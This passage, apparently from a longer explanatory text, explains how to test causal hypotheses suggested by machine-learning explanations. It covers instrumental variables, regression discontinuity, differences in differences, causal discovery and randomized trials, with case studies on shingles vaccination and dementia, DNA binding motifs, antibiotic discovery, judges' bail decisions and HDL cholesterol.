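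The calculation requires that the rota affects visits, shares no cause with failures, and affects failures only through visits. It also requires that no machine misses a visit because the second technician is working. The data can confirm only that the rota affects visits. If the second technician also tightened loose bolts in passing and this lowered the failure rate by one point, the estimate would be wrong by 1/0.3 = 3.3 points. Such errors are even larger when the instrument barely changes the visit rate.

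The proposed comparison of blood pressure drugs for testing the gallbladder hypothesis has the same structure, with the drug as the instrument and low potassium as the treatment. Diuretics can also lower sodium, so if gangrene rates differed between the drugs, experts could not tell whether low potassium or low sodium was responsible.

### Natural experiments: cut-off dates

*Regression discontinuity* compares cases just above and just below a cut-off set by a rule. For example, if the subscription company gave a discount to every customer who spent more than $5,000 a month, an analyst could compare customers who spent slightly more than that with customers who spent slightly less. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off and that people cannot control exactly which side they are on. The second assumption is safer for a cut-off based on date of birth,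 which people cannot change, than for one based on spending, because customers who learned of the rule might spend a little more to qualify.

*A natural experiment on the effect of herpes zoster vaccination on dementia* (Eyting, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a cut-off of this kind. When Wales introduced a shingles vaccine in September 2013, people born on or after 2 September 1933 could get it, while those born earlier never could. The share who got the vaccine rose from 0.01% among people born one week too early to 47.2% among those born one week later, and the two groups should otherwise be alike.

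Over seven years, being eligible lowered the chance of a new dementia diagnosis by 1.3 percentage points. Only 47.2% of the eligible people got the vaccine, so the researchers used eligibility as an instrument to estimate the effect of the vaccine itself. They estimated that the vaccine lowered the chance of a diagnosis by 3.5 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.1), a relative reduction of about 20%. The two estimates use different ranges of birth dates, so dividing 1.3 by 0.472 does not give 3.5.

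Several checks support the result. The same method found a reduction in shingles, an effect already known from clinical trials. As negative controls, Eyting and colleagues looked at other common diseases and generally found no effect. They also moved the cut-off to 2 September in other years, when nobody's eligibility had changed, and found no effect on dementia. In combined data for England and Wales, they found a similar result for deaths from dementia, a measure that depends less on whether a doctor diagnosed the disease in time.

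A direct comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people would be much weaker evidence. *Shingles vaccine linked to 24% lower dementia risk in older adults* (Williams, 2026) reports on such a comparison for a newer shingles vaccine. The lower risk may well reflect a real effect. But in Qatar, even closely matched groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated people showed a 24% gap in deaths that the vaccine studied there was not supposed to prevent.

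The Welsh estimate applies to people who were about 80 when the programme began and who got the vaccine because they were eligible. The confidence interval is also so wide that the benefit could be large or very small.

### Natural experiments: differences in differences

*Difference in differences* compares how two groups change over time. Suppose a factory with two halls starts visiting all the machines in hall A in June.

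| | Before June | After June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall A, visits from June | 34% fail | 29% fail | −5 |
| Hall B, no visits | 16% fail | 19% fail | +3 |

After June, hall A still had more failures than hall B because its machines carry heavier loads. Failures in hall B rose by 3 points, perhaps because of the summer heat. If failures in hall A would have risen as much without the visits, the effect of the visits is −5 − 3 = −8 points.

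This assumption, known as *parallel trends*, allows the halls to differ as long as the difference would have stayed constant. It fails if heat is harder on heavily loaded machines, or if managers chose hall A after an unusually bad month, since its failure rate would probably have fallen anyway. An analyst can check whether the two halls' failure rates rose and fell together in earlier months, but this cannot prove that they would have continued to do so.

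Researchers can weaken the parallel trends assumption by requiring it to hold only among cases with similar characteristics. Ahrens and colleagues do this with double machine learning in a study of how a hospital admission affects people's finances.

Eyting and colleagues used a related method to check their cut-off result. People born just after 2 September may differ slightly from those born just before it in every year, for example because of when they started school. To remove this difference, they subtracted the jump at 2 September in other years, which works if the difference was the same size in 1933. The estimated effect of the vaccine was then −3.1 points, close to the original −3.5.

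### Learning the graph from data

All these tests depend on prior knowledge of how the data arose. *Causal discovery* algorithms are meant to reduce this dependence by inferring the causal graph from the data. Many search for variables that become unrelated once another variable is held fixed.

Suppose load and failure are related overall, but unrelated among machines that run at the same temperature. Three graphs fit this pattern:

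- load → temperature → failure
- load ← temperature → failure
- load ← temperature ← failure

An algorithm that uses only such patterns cannot choose between the graphs, however many machines are in the data. An engineer who knows that a planner sets the load before the machine heats up, and that the failure comes last, can rule out all but the first graph. The choice matters because reducing the load would prevent failures only in the first graph.

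Some patterns do show the direction of causation. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate and diabetes are unrelated overall but become related among patients with the same glucose reading. If there are no hidden common causes, the reading must be an effect of both. Other algorithms infer direction from assumptions about the shape of the relationships or the noise, which is why DirectLiNGAM did well on some simulated datasets and badly on others.

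Hidden common causes are harder to handle. With only visits and failures on record, a factory where load causes both produces the same table as one where clumsy visits cause breakdowns. Some algorithms allow for hidden causes, but here they could only leave the arrow uncertain. Inoue and colleagues similarly note that automatic variable selection cannot reliably distinguish common causes from mediators and colliders without prior knowledge.

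An algorithm can still help an expert by finding where the data contradict a proposed graph. If the graph has no arrow between two variables, but the data show a strong relation between them that the graph can't explain, the graph is missing either an arrow or a hidden cause.

### Matching the test to the rival explanation

The best test depends on which rival explanation seems most likely and which assumption an expert is prepared to defend.

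| Test | Rival explanations it can rule out | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment, including double machine learning | Confounding by recorded variables | The recorded variables are enough to block every back-door path, and none is a consequence of the treatment or outcome |
| E-value | A hidden common cause that is too weak | Experts can judge how strong the plausible hidden causes are |
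| Negative control | Hidden confounding that also affects the control | The treatment cannot affect the control outcome, which shares the hidden causes |
| Other sites or periods | Chance, or confounding, selection and measurement practices specific to one setting | The settings differ in whatever might have created the association |
| Instrumental variable | Hidden confounding and reverse causation | The instrument shares no cause with the outcome and affects it only through the treatment |
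| Regression discontinuity | Hidden confounding and reverse causation | Nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the cut-off, and people cannot choose their side |
| Difference in differences | Hidden differences between groups that stay constant | Without the treatment, both groups would have changed by the same amount |

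## Testing the hypothesis by experiment

In an experiment, the analyst doesn't have to assume why some machines got a visit and others did not, because a lottery decided.

### What a lottery does

Suppose the factory's computer picks machines for visits at random, giving each a 50% chance regardless of its load. On average, half the machines in both the visited and unvisited groups then run under heavy load, and the expected failure rates are 17.5% with a visit and 25% without one. The analyst needed to know the machines' loads to get these figures from the old records, but in the trial only has to count the failures in each group. This works even if wear or another unrecorded factor affects failures, because no such factor can influence the random choice.

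In the causal graph, the lottery removes every arrow into the visit and replaces them with one arrow from the draw. The draw affects failures only through the visit, so no back-door path remains, and within the trial

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid do(x))$$

The groups will still differ a little by chance. With 463 machines in each group, the share of machines under heavy load typically differs between the groups by about 3.3 percentage points, which shifts the comparison of failure rates by about 0.9 points. Unlike the 16.5-point bias from load in the original records, these chance differences shrink as the trial includes more machines, and the usual margin of error includes them.

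Bias can return after the draw. Suppose the team skips 20% of the assigned visits and, out of habit, visits 20% of the machines that should get none. If the analyst compares visited with unvisited machines, the team's choices again partly determine which machines are in which group. Comparing the groups as the computer drew them avoids this but makes the effect look smaller. The visit rates are 80% and 20%, so if the machines whose visits depended on the draw are typical, a benefit of 7.5 points appears as 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5 points. The analyst can divide by 0.6 to recover the 7.5 points, which amounts to using the draw as an instrumental variable. Technicians on a visit may also notice breakdowns that others would miss, so the trial should count failures from an automatic log.

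### How many machines the trial needs

For two equal groups with expected failure rates p₁ and p₂, a common formula for the number of machines in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, which means that a useless treatment would appear to have an effect in 5% of trials. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For failure rates of 25% and 17.5%,

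$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.1875 + 0.1444)}{0.075^2} \approx 463$$

With 463 machines per group, the standard error of the difference is about 2.7 points, so the test detects an effect if the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.2 points. If the true difference is 7.5 points, the observed difference exceeds this threshold in four trials out of five.

The number of machines needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. With the skipped and unplanned visits described above, the trial would need about 1,290 machines per group to detect the diluted difference of 4.5 points. If visits lowered the failure rate only from 25% to 21.25%, it would need about 1,980 per group. The manager should therefore plan for the smallest reduction that would justify the cost of the visits, rather than the reduction estimated from the records.

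The trial is unbiased even if the load is unknown, but knowing it still helps. About 410 machines per group are enough if the computer randomly assigns heavily and lightly loaded machines separately and the analysis compares the groups within each load level.

### Changing the right thing

A trial tests the change that somebody makes, which may differ from the feature in the chart. To find out whether vibration causes breakdowns, an engineer could randomly assign pumps to get new bearings, rubber mounts or no change. New bearings and rubber mounts both reduce vibration. If breakdowns fall only in the pumps with new bearings, worn bearings are a cause and the vibration was probably a symptom. If breakdowns fall equally with new bearings and with rubber mounts, vibration itself probably does damage.

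To fit a new bearing, the mechanic also has to open the pump, clean it and tighten it again. A fourth group, in which the mechanic does the same work but puts the old bearing back, would separate the effect of the new bearing from the effect of the service. Medical trials use placebos for the same reason.

### When a simple trial is not possible

Some comparisons would be unethical. A hospital could not deny intensive care to patients with asthma to find out whether it saves them, and doctors could not leave low potassium untreated to see whether it harms the gallbladder. Doctors might, however, compare two speeds of correction that they consider equally safe. A factory manager who refuses to cancel any visits can instead assign extra ones by lottery. If there are too few visits for every machine, or if every machine will eventually get a new schedule, the manager can draw lots to decide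 which machines go first.

Other trials would take too long. If pumps last ten years, an engineer can run them on a test bench at high load or measure bearing wear after a few months. Both shortcuts need evidence that their results apply to breakdowns in normal use, because a bench may produce failures that never occur there, and a treatment that reduces wear may not reduce breakdowns. For very slow outcomes, such as dementia, a natural experiment may be more practical.

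Treating one machine can also affect another. Suppose visits to one group use up spare parts, and failures in the other group rise from 25% to 28%. The trial would then show a benefit of 10.5 points instead of 7.5. The usual solution is to assign whole factory halls, each with its own technicians and parts. This takes more machines, because machines in one hall share heat, dust and operators, so each additional one provides less new information. With m machines per hall and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the sample has to grow by a factor of

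$$1 + (m - 1)\,\rho$$

With 20 machines per hall and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial would need about 900 machines, or 45 halls, in each group.

### Binding rules in DNA

Some researchers have tested hypotheses from a model's explanations by experiment. A well-known example comes from molecular biology. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help to switch genes on or off. Each recognises a *motif*, a short pattern of DNA letters, but nearby motifs can also affect how strongly the protein binds. In *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax*, Avsec, Weilert and colleagues (2021) looked for the rules behind this effect in mouse stem cells.

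Their model, BPNet, is a convolutional neural network, which scans its input for local patterns. It reads 1,000 letters of DNA and predicts where and how strongly each of four proteins will bind. To explain the predictions, they used DeepLIFT, which traces an output back through the network and gives every input letter an attribution. Another program then grouped stretches with high attributions into motifs.

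The attributions around motifs for the protein Nanog rose and fell about every 10.5 letters, roughly one turn of the DNA helix. Avsec and colleagues also experimented on the model by inserting pairs of motifs into random sequences at various distances and recording how the predictions changed. A motif for the protein Sox2 increased the predicted binding of Nanog nearby, but a Nanog motif did not increase the predicted binding of Sox2.

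Counting which distances between motifs are common would have been misleading. Of the most frequent 1% of distances, 83% came from the remains of ancient viruses that had copied themselves around the genome. Two motifs can sit at the same distance in thousands of places because one ancestral virus contained both, whether or not the distance matters for binding. The shared ancestor is a common cause, and recognising it required biological knowledge.

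Avsec and colleagues tested the predictions in living cells by using CRISPR gene editing to change two letters in either the Sox2 or the Nanog motif of one region that contained both.

| Edited motif | Protein | Prediction | Result in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sox2 | Sox2 | Binding at the motif disappears | As predicted |
| Nanog | Sox2 | No change | No noticeable change |
| Sox2 | Nanog | Binding falls across the region | Almost gone near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
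| Nanog | Nanog | Binding disappears at the motif and falls nearby | As predicted |

This is a causal test of the real outcome because the researchers chose the edits, so no property of a cell could have determined which edit it got. They made three independent cell lines for each edit, in case one had picked up another mutation, and found that binding at known sites elsewhere in the genome had not changed. The second row is especially convincing, because a model that had only learned that the two motifs occur together could easily have predicted an effect in both directions.

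The experiment covered only one region, which Avsec and colleagues chose because it showed the patterns they were interested in. They also didn't move a motif to a different distance, so the rule about 10.5 letters has weaker support than the rule about direction. *InfluenceNet*, a preprint from November 2025, found the same spacing with a different neural network trained on the same kind of binding data. This makes a quirk of BPNet an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't test the spacing experimentally.

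### Substructures of antibiotics

In 2024, Wong and colleagues used explanations to search for antibiotics. They measured how 39,312 compounds affected the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms connected by bonds, and used these networks to predict the activity of about 12 million other compounds. For promising molecules, a search algorithm looked for a *rationale*, a part of the molecule that the model scores highly without the rest. Chemists can use a rationale more easily than a list of attributions to single atoms, because it can define a class of related compounds.

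The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. Active compounds were more common in the classes defined by rationales, and compounds from one class reduced infections with drug-resistant *S. aureus* in mice.

Adding a compound to a dish of bacteria or giving it to an infected mouse is an intervention, so these tests show what the compounds do. They are less direct evidence about the substructures, because molecules that share one substructure often resemble each other in other ways. To find out whether a particular substructure is responsible for the effect, a chemist would have to alter it, keep the rest of the molecule as similar as possible, and test both versions.

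### Judges and faces

In the judges study, the explanation had to produce a new hypothesis. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) examined how judges in a North Carolina county decide who must wait for trial in jail. They trained a convolutional network to predict the decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. Its AUROC was only 0.625, but judges are hard to predict, and the face accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that any of their models could predict.

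Attribution maps did not help them find out why. When they tried one on a network that estimates age, it highlighted almost the entire face. A map also doesn't show how a feature would have to change to alter the prediction. They therefore used a second network, which generates realistic faces, to gradually alter a face until the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. In one pair, the predicted chance was 41% for one version and 13% for the other.

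Ludwig and Mullainathan then had other people name the difference, since researchers can project their own ideas onto such images. They showed each of 54 participants 50 pairs of faces. The participants guessed which face had the higher predicted risk and learned the answer after every guess. Their accuracy started close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then described the same feature, how well-groomed the person looked. The researchers repeated the procedure with grooming held roughly constant, and new participants named a second feature, a fuller or heavier face.

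Another 343 people rated the grooming in all 32,881 real photos. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the gap for heavy faces was 7 points. The gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Adjusting for demographics, other facial features and people's guesses about the decision hardly changed the association with heavy faces, but it halved the association with grooming, which was then only borderline significant.

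In a laboratory experiment, participants decided whether to jail hypothetical defendants. The researchers randomly altered the defendants' photos to make them look more or less well-groomed, or more or less heavy-faced. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions.

| Step | Did the researchers set the feature? | What the step can show |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting decisions from photos | No | Photos contain information about the decisions |
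| Altering faces and running the model again | Yes, in the model's input | What changes the prediction |
| Rating real photos | No | Which features go with the judges' decisions |
| Deciding about randomly altered photos | Yes | What influences the participants |

None of the four steps tests causation in judges' decisions. The laboratory experiment comes closest, but its participants were not judges and their choices sent nobody to jail. In court, grooming could be correlated with something else the judge notices, such as how the defendant behaves. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that grooming and heavy faces were not simply signs of drug use, mental illness or poverty, and they leave proof of causation to later work. Researchers could test for causation directly by offering a random half of defendants a shave and clean clothes before the hearing.

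The study also shows a limit of asking experts for hypotheses. When Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 people at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what judges base these decisions on, nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. Yet these practitioners could predict decisions from photos about as well as the network. Experts may therefore miss a good hypothesis even when they are well qualified to suggest how to test it.

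### A strong predictor with no effect

Medicine has an example of a good predictor that researchers changed without changing the outcome. People with low HDL ("good") cholesterol have more heart attacks, and standard risk calculators use HDL as an input. In the ACCELERATE trial, published in 2017, researchers randomly assigned 12,092 high-risk patients to the drug evacetrapib or a placebo. The drug more than doubled HDL levels, but over about two years, 12.9% of the patients taking it had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 12.8% of those on the placebo.

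The idea of raising HDL came from decades of research rather than an attribution chart, but a chart for one of these calculators would have encouraged the same idea. The trial shows that a well-established predictor with a plausible mechanism can be a poor target for treatment. It doesn't prove that every way of raising HDL is useless, because a drug's other effects can cancel a benefit.

### How often attributions point to causes

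Cases like BPNet and the antibiotics do not establish a general success rate. Four correct predictions in one chosen region do not show that all the binding rules are right. Researchers also tend to test the hypotheses they find most promising, and journals prefer results that confirm them.

The invented field with 1,000 highly ranked features, of which 200 are causes, shows how much this can matter. If laboratories test all 1,000 with 80% power, they detect 160 of the causes. At the 5% significance level, 40 of the 800 features that are not causes also appear to have an effect by chance, so 200 tests succeed and 800 fail. If journals publish all the successes but only one failure in ten, readers see 200 successes and 80 failures. The published success rate is then 71%, although only 20% of the features are causes.

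The published cases also come from fields where confounding is less of a problem. A protein that binds to DNA does not change the sequence, so binding cannot cause the motif. In the antibiotic data, laboratory researchers applied every compound. Attributions probably point to causes less often in hospital and factory records, where staff chose the treatments.

Simulations provide a success rate without publication bias, because the person who wrote the simulation knows the right answer. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) compared the true order of the ten most important features with the order given by various explanation methods in 500 simulated datasets. In one setting, the median agreement was typically between 0.3 and 0.8, where 1 means the same order, and agreement was negative in some runs. An analyst with a single real dataset could not tell whether it resembled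 a good run or a bad one. A simulated success rate also depends on the simulation's design, and it can't replace a count of real experiments.

Medical researchers partly solved the publication problem by registering trials before they start, so that others can see which results were never published. Researchers who test hypotheses from attributions could do the same. Each entry would contain the full ranking of features, the feature they chose to test and why, the change they plan to make, and the expected size of the effect. They would add the result later, whatever it was. Readers would need the full ranking to see how many highly ranked features the researchers skipped.

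The record would also need a comparison group. If 40% of highly ranked features turn out to be causes, the attributions have helped only if features that experts choose without them turn out to be causes less often. Researchers could decide at random whether each hypothesis they test comes from the top of the ranking or from the experts' own list. By the same formula as for the machines, distinguishing a success rate of 40% from one of 20% takes about 80 hypotheses in each group, even if every experiment gives the right answer. No hospital could run that many trials, but laboratories that edit DNA and researchers who study AI agents could.
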